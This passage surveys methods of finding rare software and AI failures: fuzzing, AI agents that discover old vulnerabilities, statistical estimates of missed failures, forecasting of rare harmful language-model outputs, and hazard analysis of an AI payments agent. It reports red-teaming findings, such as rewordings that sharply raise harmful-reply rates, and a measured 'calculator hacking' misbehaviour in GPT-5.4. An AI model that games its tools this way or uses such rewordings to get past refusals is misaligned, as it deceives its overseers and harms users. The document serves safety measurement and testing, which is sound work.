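New harnesses have exposed some very old bugs. In 2024, Google used language models to write harnesses for OSS-Fuzz and found an OpenSSL vulnerability that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it (The Hacker News, 2024). FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes another OpenSSL bug, which was 25 years old and which researchers found when they repaired a broken harness. The image programs ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick had already been widely fuzzed and audited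 when they joined OSS-Fuzz. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that the service found security problems in each within hours, and more than 425 in the two together.

GitHub's researcher also thinks OSS-Fuzz gives some developers false confidence. They enrol a project, feel that Google is protecting it and stop paying attention. A few projects no longer compiled on the service, so it wasn't testing them. This supports the complaint that automation can make people overestimate how much they have searched, although OSS-Fuzz has also helped remove a great many bugs.

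### Two programs or a thousand

Since people have to build harnesses, they also have to decide which programs to build them for. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues (2020) tested two ways of deciding. They had noticed that hackers tend to put a great deal of work into one piece of software before they have any sign that it contains bugs, and they called this depth-first search. In their breadth-first alternative, people do just enough work to start a fuzzer on one program, then move on to the next while the fuzzer runs.

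Twelve people from US Cyber Command took part in the experiment in November 2019. After the participants had trained for a day, the researchers split them into two teams of six with similar experience. Each team spent four working days on one strategy, then the teams swapped strategies for another four. Without the swap, a difference in skill between the teams would look like a difference between the strategies.

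Both teams searched OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. In the depth-first weeks they targeted dropbear, a remote-login server, and uhttpd, a web server. Both run by default and accept network connections, which makes them natural choices for an attacker. In the breadth-first weeks the teams could choose from about 1,000 other packages. Their leaders told them to pick programs they could deal with in about two hours and to give up quickly if they got stuck.

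The results of fuzzing depend on chance, so the researchers then ran every harness in three separate 24-hour trials and counted the distinct bugs in each.

| Team and week | Strategy | Harnesses built | Bugs in each trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, week 1 | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, week 2 | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, week 1 | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, week 2 | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

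The teams found roughly ten times as many bugs when they searched broadly as when they searched deeply. Both teams built about five times as many harnesses in the broad search, and each harness found more than twice as many bugs on average. The broad search also found several serious bugs that let a program write outside its allotted memory, while the deep search found none of these. All the bugs from the deep search were in dropbear. The researchers had deliberately chosen a four-year-old version of OpenWrt and counted bugs that later versions had fixed, so some of the bugs that were new to the teams were already known to others.

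Nosco and colleagues required a p-value below 0.020. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the strategies were equally good. Comparing the two strategies gave 0.038 within Team A and 0.032 within Team B, and comparing the teams in the first week gave 0.032, so none of the three comparisons met the threshold. Pooling both teams' results gave 0.002, which met it.

The misses are not very damaging. The test uses only the ranks of the results, and every breadth-first trial beat every depth-first one, so with three trials on each side the p-value could hardly have been lower. But the pooled result is weaker than it looks. The trials were repeat runs of the same harnesses, which show how much the fuzzer's luck varied but give little indication of how other people would have done, and there were still only two teams. The best evidence is the size of the gap in both teams.

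A more serious objection is that the pools of targets were very unequal. With 1,000 programs to choose from, a team can look for easy bugs and skip anything difficult. The two depth-first targets also took more skill to analyse than the average package. Nosco and colleagues accept that the larger pool had more bugs to find, but they argue that real systems also contain many programs with bugs, and that committing to a single program is not the easiest way to find them.

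That answer works well for a team that wants as many bugs as possible, or any way into a router, but poorly for the developers of uhttpd, who can't swap their web server for something easier to test. The experiment shows that breadth finds more bugs per week when searchers are free to choose their targets, but not that a shallow search of one system beats a deep one.

Four days may also be too short for a deep search. As an example of a successful one, Nosco and colleagues mention Google's Project Zero, whose researchers found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year with tools they had built.

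Their strategy also has room for depth. Beginners try the simplest thing that might work on each program. If they get stuck, they write down what they learned and put the program in a queue for someone more experienced. Experts work only on programs that are exceptionally important or that show clear signs of bugs nobody has yet pinned down. By then they have the beginners' notes and often a working harness. In the depth-first weeks, the beginners soon ran out of easy tasks and contributed little for the rest of the week. The experiment didn't measure how much the hand-over to experts adds, but handing programs over this way is a sensible use of experts' scarce time.

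### Running a line without triggering its fault

A faulty line of code can run many times without failing. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran a short web server function 1,910 times without a crash. The function divides by zero when a value in the user's request is exactly 4,312. If that value were equally likely to be any of 65,536 numbers, 1,910 runs would have only a 3% chance of hitting 4,312.

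Coverage doesn't help the fuzzer here. A request with the value 4,311 runs the same code as one with the value 7, so the fuzzer can't detect that it is getting closer. GitHub's researcher suggests dividing the values into ranges and having the fuzzer treat each range as new code. This creates so many extra places to explore that it is practical only for a few variables, and someone has to guess which ones matter.

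Some bugs also appear only with larger inputs or longer runs than a fuzzer allows. AFL normally limits inputs to about one megabyte, but a bug in the library libxml2 needs an input of more than two gigabytes. Fuzzers usually stop each test after a fraction of a second so they can run many more, but a colleague of GitHub's researcher found a bug in Poppler whose demonstration took 12 hours to run.

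An FFmpeg bug that Anthropic announced in April 2026 combined several of these difficulties. It was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the decoder keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with 65,535 meaning no slice. But the decoder numbered slices from zero with no upper limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last would get the number 65,535. The decoder would then treat an empty position as part of that slice, and the program would crash.

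Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. Ordinary videos have a handful of slices per frame, so presumably all those runs had far too few to trigger the flaw. AFL gives some credit to an input that repeats a piece of code more often, but it treats all counts from 128 upwards as the same. A fuzzer therefore has little to guide it from a few hundred slices to 65,536. The flaw had been exploitable for 16 years, and human reviewers had missed it too.

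### Agents that read the code

Anthropic found the FFmpeg bug with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had not released to the public. Carlini and colleagues placed the model in an isolated environment with a program and its source code and asked it to find a vulnerability. Working as an agent, the model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it could demonstrate a bug or reported that there was none.

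The researchers ran many agents in parallel and gave each a different file, because otherwise hundreds of them might have found the same bug. They also had the model rate how likely each file was to contain an interesting bug, on a scale from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. The agents began with the highest-rated files and worked down. At the end, another agent checked the reports and filtered out trivial problems.

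This plan is broad across files and deep within each one. The ratings work much like the "suspicion testing" that Hamlet and Taylor recommended in 1990, except that the suspicions come from a model. Neither the ratings nor the instructions specify a particular bug, so the method can find failures nobody anticipated.

The oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It was in code that tracks which network data has arrived. To cause a crash, a number has to count as below one limit and above another at the same time. These seemingly contradictory conditions can both hold because the computer stores the numbers in 32 bits and compares them incorrectly when they are extremely far apart. Normal network traffic never contains such values, and a random input is unlikely to supply one while the rest of the program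 is in the right state. An agent that can read the code can work out what the crash requires and build an input to match.

These searches still took many attempts. The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found several other vulnerabilities.

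Anthropic also ran each of its models once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Its earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the lowest of five severity levels 150 to 175 times and the next level about 100 times. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two levels. Since every model had the same number of runs, this is fairly good evidence that a more capable generator finds more crashes, even in a very broad and shallow search.

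### What the agents' finds do and don't prove

Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison in which a team of fuzzing experts had the same $10,000 and the same few weeks, so its results do not show that agents have overtaken fuzzers. Anthropic was also testing its own model and chose the most interesting bugs to describe.

Fuzzers were also at a disadvantage because they had been running on FFmpeg for years, and developers had fixed much of what they found. The remaining bugs were disproportionately the kind that fuzzers miss, so almost any different method would have had an advantage. If agents had searched for ten years first, fuzzers might have looked impressive. Teams have good reason to change methods when one stops producing results, but the first finds from a new method are weak evidence about which is better overall.

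Mythos Preview made some of its discoveries through fuzzing. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, a public record of one vulnerability, credits the model with finding a memory error in an FFmpeg audio decoder that three separate fuzzing runs had reproduced. Two more of Anthropic's FFmpeg records, *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* and *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, also describe crashes from fuzzed audio. Treating agents and fuzzers as competitors is rather artificial, since an agent can use a fuzzer as one of its tools.

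Other people soon found the H.264 bug again with cheaper models. The blogger tosanjay writes that several teams rediscovered it from the source code, and describes finding the same pattern in the compiled program with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for less than $12. This doesn't mean $12 would have been enough to find the bug originally, because knowing where to look and what type of fault to look for removes most of the search. The instructions told the model to look at H.264, and when the first attempt failed to connect the steps, tosanjay refined the analysis rules and tried again. The final report still labelled the bug plausible but unverified.

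The April search was also far from exhaustive, even though it ran a very capable model several hundred times on a single library. A company called depthfirst later reported that an AI agent had found 21 previously unknown FFmpeg vulnerabilities at a cost of about $1,000, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*. In July, InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (2026) covered another critical FFmpeg flaw, which had also gone undetected for 16 years.

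Google still considers both fuzzing and AI agents useful. In July 2026, Kilian and Ingram argued in *From Finding to Fixing* that continuously scanning large projects with the most capable models costs too much for most open-source developers, and that AI scanners often report bugs that aren't real. Fuzzing raises almost no false alarms, since each report comes with an input that makes the program fail. Google can also afford to run fuzzers every day, so they can catch many new bugs soon after a developer introduces them. Agents seem most useful for old, well-tested code where fuzzers have stopped finding bugs.

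## Estimating what a search has missed

When a search stops finding failures, the team can't tell whether few are left or the search is bad at finding the rest. Statistical methods can use the rare failures a search found to estimate roughly how many it missed. These estimates rely on assumptions about how the team chose its tests, and many automated searches violate those assumptions.

### Species nobody has seen

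Ecologists have the same problem when they survey insects in a rainforest. They catch some of the insects and sort them into species, but they miss an unknown number of rare species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software testing. Each test input counts as one insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about it, such as the path it takes through the program or the way it crashes. The main hypothesis is that the rare species already found carry almost all the available information about those still missing.

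Suppose the railway team sends its assistant 10,000 random prompts and finds 40 kinds of failure. Twelve kinds appeared once, six appeared twice, and the others appeared more often. The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is the number of kinds seen once, f₁, divided by the number of tests, n:

f₁/n = 12/10,000 = 0.0012.

To see why this works, we can pick one of the 10,000 prompts at random and imagine that it had come last. It would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other prompt had produced the same kind. If each reply shows at most one kind of failure, that is true of exactly 12 prompts. The next prompt should therefore have about a 12 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new kind, so the team can expect to run about 830 more prompts before it finds one.

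The discovery probability covers all the undiscovered kinds together and gives no hint of how many there are. For that, ecologists use a formula called Chao1, which also needs the number of kinds seen twice, f₂. If the search has found S kinds so far, the estimated total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂) = 40 + 0.9999 × 144/12 ≈ 52.

The assistant therefore has an estimated 12 or more kinds of failure that the team hasn't seen. The figure is a minimum because the formula tends to underestimate unless all the kinds are about equally common. For example, a thousand kinds that each appear once in a million prompts would add about ten to the number seen once and almost nothing to the number seen twice, so the team's results are compatible with more than 1,000 kinds of failure as well as with 52. So many rare failures would be realistic, since bugs found by fuzzing vary so much in frequency that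 each new one takes exponentially more work to find.

Böhme tried the estimates on a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL, which was testing an image library. AFL normally displays the time since it last found a new path. After half a day this was 18 minutes, and after a full day it was 31 seconds, which suggested that discoveries were speeding up. The Good-Turing estimate correctly indicated that they were slowing down. After half a day, AFL had taken 447 paths exactly once in about 64 million tests, which gave an estimated wait of a minute and a half for the next new path. After a full day, the estimated wait was 15 minutes.

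The Chao1 formula put the total number of paths at about 6,400 after half a day and about 5,200 after a full day. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimate was 5,408. The first estimate was therefore too high and the second too low, both by less than a fifth. AFL found no crashes all week. Since a crash would have counted as a new species, the discovery probability was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal a crash.

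### What a clean record is worth

If a team finds no failures, it has seen no kind of failure exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That estimate is clearly too optimistic after ten tests, and it may still be too optimistic after a million.

A better guide is the rule of three. To find the failure rate p that would let n independent tests all pass only 5% of the time, solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

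If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. An assistant with a million uses a day could fail 300 times a day and still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure.

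The rule is useful for unanticipated failures because p covers every kind of failure that the judge would recognise, whether or not anyone had thought of it. In practice, though, the bound is often looser. Williams and colleagues used a sample of about 700,000 replies to try to rule out any common new type of misbehaviour in real use of GPT-5.4. The rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types, which raised the bound to 0.003%, nearly seven times as high. The audit found no new types, but one just below the bound could still occur almost 30 times in every million replies.

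### What the tests have to be like

These calculations assume that every test is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. To predict failures in real use, the team also needs that distribution to resemble real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. People looking for faults deliberately choose difficult or suspicious cases, so the share of their tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often users will have trouble. Results can also differ widely between ordinary-looking tests. In one evaluation Zhao describes, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability depended heavily on the assumed mix of questions.

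The number of kinds left is also a poor measure of danger. A study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years of running time. As Zhao points out, removing 100 of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten times as many. But rare faults matter more when a system is widely used. A million copies running continuously would hit a 5,000-year fault about every two days.

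Automatically generated tests are often less independent than they look. If a model writes 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 originals, and the assistant handles every version of an original the same way, the team effectively has 100 tests. If none of them finds a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% rather than 0.03%.

The team also needs a consistent way to count kinds of failure. Suppose a colleague decides that six of the 12 kinds seen once are variants of more common ones. That leaves 34 kinds, with six seen once and six seen twice. The discovery probability halves to 0.0006, and the estimated number of unseen kinds drops from 12 to three. These estimates change even though the assistant has not, so it is best to settle the counting rule before looking at the results.

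A faulty judge can distort the estimate more. If those six kinds were false alarms, the effect would be the same as merging them. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound after a clean record doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. If the judge can never recognise a particular kind, as with the double refund when nobody checks the accounts, a clean record sets no bound on that kind. A second judge may not help, because two judges can agree and both be wrong. Somebody has to check a sample of the verdicts against better evidence.

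### When the search adapts

Coverage-guided fuzzers don't draw their tests from a fixed distribution, and neither do red-teaming systems that build on their most successful attacks. After a fuzzer saves an input that took a rare path, many mutations of that input take the same path. This soon removes the path from the count of those seen only once, which lowers the Good-Turing estimate even though the new tests may provide no information about the rest of the program. The saved input can also make nearby undiscovered paths easier to reach, which raises the true probability of discovering one.

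Ten minutes into the run on the image library, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. The extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Later forecasts were much closer. Böhme also ran AFL on six programs for a total of more than eight months and reported fairly small errors, which shrank as the tests accumulated. However, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk when coverage guides the fuzzer.

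A team can avoid much of this bias by setting aside part of its budget for a plain random sample and basing its estimates only on that. It can also correct for the bias through importance sampling, if it knows how far its search departs from real use. For instance, if it tests conversations in Welsh 100 times as often as they occur in real use, it can count each failure there as a hundredth of a failure. This doesn't work for an attacker model that keeps changing its approach in ways whose probability nobody can estimate.

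### Failures the generator cannot produce

No estimate covers failures that the generator cannot produce. Böhme accepts this and limits every statistical claim to the inputs that AFL can create from its seeds and mutations. With an English-only generator, more tests would keep lowering the railway's estimated risk while the assistant continued to pay passengers twice.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same limit in terms of an attacker. The Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester. An AI agent that reads the source code searches differently, so the estimate doesn't apply to it.

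A low discovery probability is therefore a good reason to stop using a particular generator, but a weak reason to release the system. A team could learn more by trying a second generator, such as one that starts from real conversations, and checking how many of the failures it finds are new.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers test language models on thousands of queries and then release them to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from such tests how a model will behave after release. Their method covers behaviours that a developer can name in advance, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A model's replies to the same query vary, so each query has what they call an elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour. A thousand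 test queries may all be refused, yet some will have had a higher chance than others of getting an answer.

Their method estimates this probability for every test query and converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The method fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

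For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it falls to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the developer would probably never have seen it in testing.

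Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous direction. In a smaller test with full replies, the method was right three times out of four about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

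These forecasts are useful to a developer who would otherwise know only that its tests found no failures. But the largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and going from a test set to billions of queries requires a much larger one. The method also assumes that users send the same sort of queries as the testers, which attackers have no reason to do. It has a more basic limitation for unanticipated failures, because someone has to specify a behaviour before anyone can measure its probability.

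### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

Newer work has mostly tried to measure rare behaviour with fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started by using brute force, sending 313 harmful requests to five small models and collecting 10,000 replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it gave 10,000 random replies.

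They then used importance sampling to reduce the work. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sampled replies from that version, and adjusted how much each harmful reply counted. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a reply, that reply counted as a thousandth of a failure. The results matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

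Measuring one prompt this precisely is a deep kind of testing, but Angell and colleagues also show why it isn't enough. They had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. The original wording of one request had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of getting a harmful reply from the model Phi-4, but the worst rewording had a chance of 1.5 in 1,000. A team that tested only the original wording would have estimated its risk very accurately but missed the much higher risk from rewording it.

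Red-teaming finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, but it usually loses track of how likely those prompts were in the first place. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep track by searching in stages. They start with random prompts, keep those with the most extreme results, and generate variations that are at least as extreme, in a way that preserves the original probabilities. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of about one in 1,000. The method sometimes needed only 200 replies. So far it has measured only overlong and repetitive replies, using prompts made of randomly chosen words. Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

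*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a similar idea for benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. Its method learns which inputs tend to cause mistakes and tests those more often. For error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, the standard error was about 1% of the rate itself.

Williams and colleagues ran the most realistic check, comparing forecasts with what happened after release. They used simulated conversations to forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour in each of three OpenAI models, and most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was already a known problem. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main reason seems to be that the simulation didn't reproduce the real software environment closely enough.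 Across all types, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption for most of the types whose rates had changed by at least half.

### How much testing alone can prove

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of this kind of evidence decades ago. Regulators often want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

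Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours, which is more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

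Engineers had hoped to shorten this by studying how a program improves as they fix its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in tests of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average wait for the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

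The reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can gather, so these results don't set one limit for all software. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complain that people had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. Evidence is easier to gather for chatbots than for flight computers, because a company can run huge numbers of conversations at the same time.

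However, faster testing makes other doubts more important, including whether the test set-up and the judge are reliable. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails in fewer than one conversation in a billion, a company would need three billion conversations without a failure. A judge that wrongly flagged one good conversation in 10,000 would produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check. Littlewood and Strigini advise combining testing with other evidence, such as formal proofs and records of how similar systems have performed. In 1993 they found that even the combined evidence often fell short of the most demanding requirements by several orders of magnitude.

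## Hazard analysis by structured questioning

Hazard analysis can identify possible failures without running the system. A team describes how the system should work, then goes through the description with a fixed set of questions about what could go wrong. The team can consider a failure that would happen once in a billion uses as easily as one that would happen every day. But the analysis shows only that a failure is conceivable, and the team usually needs tests or experience to find out whether it happens.

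This section uses one example to compare the main methods. Suppose a company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from an email inbox, compares each one with the original order, looks up the supplier's account number in a database and tells the bank to pay. A manager has to approve any payment above £10,000.

### FMEA: one component at a time

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system or process part by part. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how hospitals do it. People from several professions map the process and list how each step could fail, why, and with what effect. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which helps the team decide what to deal with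 first.

For example, the part of the agent that reads invoices might miss a decimal point and turn £1,250.00 into £125,000. The team scores this 8 for severity and 3 for probability, but only 2 for difficulty of detection, because a manager has to approve such a large sum. Multiplying the scores gives 48. The supplier database might also contain an old account number. The team scores that failure 7, 4 and 8, which gives 224.

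Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores because they are only rankings. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A failure scored 3 for severity and 8 on the other two scales has a product of 192, and so does one scored 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second. A team that uses these products to choose which failures to study in depth may therefore choose badly.

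FMEA covers a broad range of components, including ones nobody suspects, and can trace the effects of each failure deep into the system. It handles combinations of failures poorly. A list of 15 failures has 105 possible pairs, but the worksheet normally has no rows for pairs. It also has no obvious place for an accident in which every component works as designed.

### HAZOP: departures from the plan

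A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what a system should do instead of from its parts. The method is common in the chemical industry, where a team might examine the flow of liquid through a pipe. The team combines each flow with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse", and works out what each combination could mean. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP among the strategies it carries over from older industries to systems built on language models.

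With the agent's payments as the flow, part of the worksheet could look like this:

| Guide word | Meaning for a payment | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The supplier gets nothing | The invoice went into the junk folder |
| More | The supplier gets too much, or gets paid twice | The supplier sent the same invoice again as a reminder |
| Late | The money arrives after the due date | The manager who approves payments was on holiday |
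| Reverse | The company pays money it should have received | The agent mistook a credit note, which records money the supplier owes, for an invoice |

Applying "reverse" to a payment leads to a realistic failure the team might otherwise have missed, even though the word sounds silly there. HAZOP gets its breadth from trying every guide word on every flow, and its depth from tracing the causes and consequences of each result.

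The guide words describe departures from a plan, so they are less useful when the plan is wrong. Suppose the company wants every genuine invoice paid on the day it arrives. One day unusually many arrive and the agent pays them all. The company can't pay its staff the next morning, even though each payment was correct, on time and in the right direction.

### STPA: commands and feedback

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is designed for accidents in which no component has broken. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed.

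*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides STPA into four stages. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them. It then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what feedback comes back. Next, it looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would cause a hazard in some situation. Finally, it writes scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could occur.

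To find the unsafe control actions, the team considers four possibilities for every command. The agent might fail to pay an invoice that is due. It might pay when it shouldn't, for example when the company has already paid. It might pay at the wrong time, such as before the goods arrive. Or it might keep paying for too long, for instance by making a monthly payment after the contract ends.

Suppose the team looks for a scenario behind the double payment. The bank normally confirms a payment within seconds, but on a busy day it takes 40. The agent waits 30 seconds, assumes the payment has failed and sends it again. The bank carries out both instructions because both are valid. The manager's daily summary lists each invoice only once, so nobody notices. A HAZOP team would probably have found the double payment through the word "more", but an STPA team is more likely to find the slow confirmation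 and the misleading summary because it looks specifically at feedback.

In STPA, the team searches broadly when it lists unsafe actions and in depth when it writes scenarios for them. The lists can be long. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) describes an analysis of electric air taxis in which the analysts identified 318 unsafe control actions and gave 110 of them high priority.

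*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) gives a formula for the number of candidates to check:

N = 4 × (A + C × A + S × C × A),

where A is the number of actuators (parts that carry out commands), C the number of controllers and S the number of sensors. The 4 is for the four ways a command can be unsafe. The invoice system has one actuator (the link to the bank), two controllers (the agent and the manager) and three sources of information that can count as sensors (the inbox, the supplier database and the bank's confirmations). That makes 4 × (1 + 2 + 6) = 36 candidates.

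If the team forgets to draw the bank's confirmations, the formula gives 28 candidates. The team could check all 28 and believe the analysis was complete without having considered the slow confirmation. Each candidate also covers a problem along only one path, so none covers one false signal that misleads both the agent and the manager at once.

### Two teams with different lists

If structured questioning were reliable, two competent teams would find roughly the same failures. Shebl and colleagues tested this with two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. Each team carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results:

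| | Team 1 | Team 2 | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | about 50 | about 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were most important. Team 2's risk priority numbers added up to 4,518 and team 1's to 1,165.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. Team 1 found 17 of the 50 failures on team 2's list, or 34%. If it found the same share of all possible failures, there were about 50/0.34 ≈ 147 in total. The two lists together contain 83, so both teams would have missed about 64. The true number missed could be higher, because obvious failures are likely to appear on both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

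It could also be lower, since two people may describe the same failure differently. Tetteh and colleagues had this problem when they compared analyses by different language models. Their software initially reported total disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. Matching items by meaning instead of shared words raised measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points. The hospital result also comes from only two teams, and some of the differences may reflect real differences between the hospitals.

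Even so, a second independent team seems well worthwhile, since each team found about 33 failures that the other missed. The study didn't test whether a single team could have found as many with twice the time. The average FMEA in healthcare already takes about 96 hours of staff time, according to figures Westgard quotes. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a trial at a children's hospital in which staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA and completed eight, while seven of the others failed for lack of time. A hospital therefore has its own choice between breadth and depth, because a second team for one process may leave another with none.

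### Predictions against real incidents

Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic lists with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither team had listed. This was an "unknown known" in Aven's sense, because the reports came from before the analysis or around the same time, so the trust had the information that the teams missed.

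In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024) compared the failures their radiotherapy department in Germany had predicted with later staff reports. The department had listed 23 failure modes for its standard treatment. Over the next 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis. Ninety-one of these matched 11 of the predicted failure modes, and nobody reported the other 12. From the remaining 42 reports, the department identified 16 failure modes it had missed.

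The predictions therefore covered about two thirds of the relevant reports, but the missed failure modes had risk priority numbers about as high as those of the original 23. The highest was for an administrator mistyping a patient's details, failing to find the existing record and creating a second one. Some of the 16 were possible contributors to a reported problem and had not necessarily occurred. The reporting form also had a button for each predicted failure, which may have encouraged staff to choose one of those.

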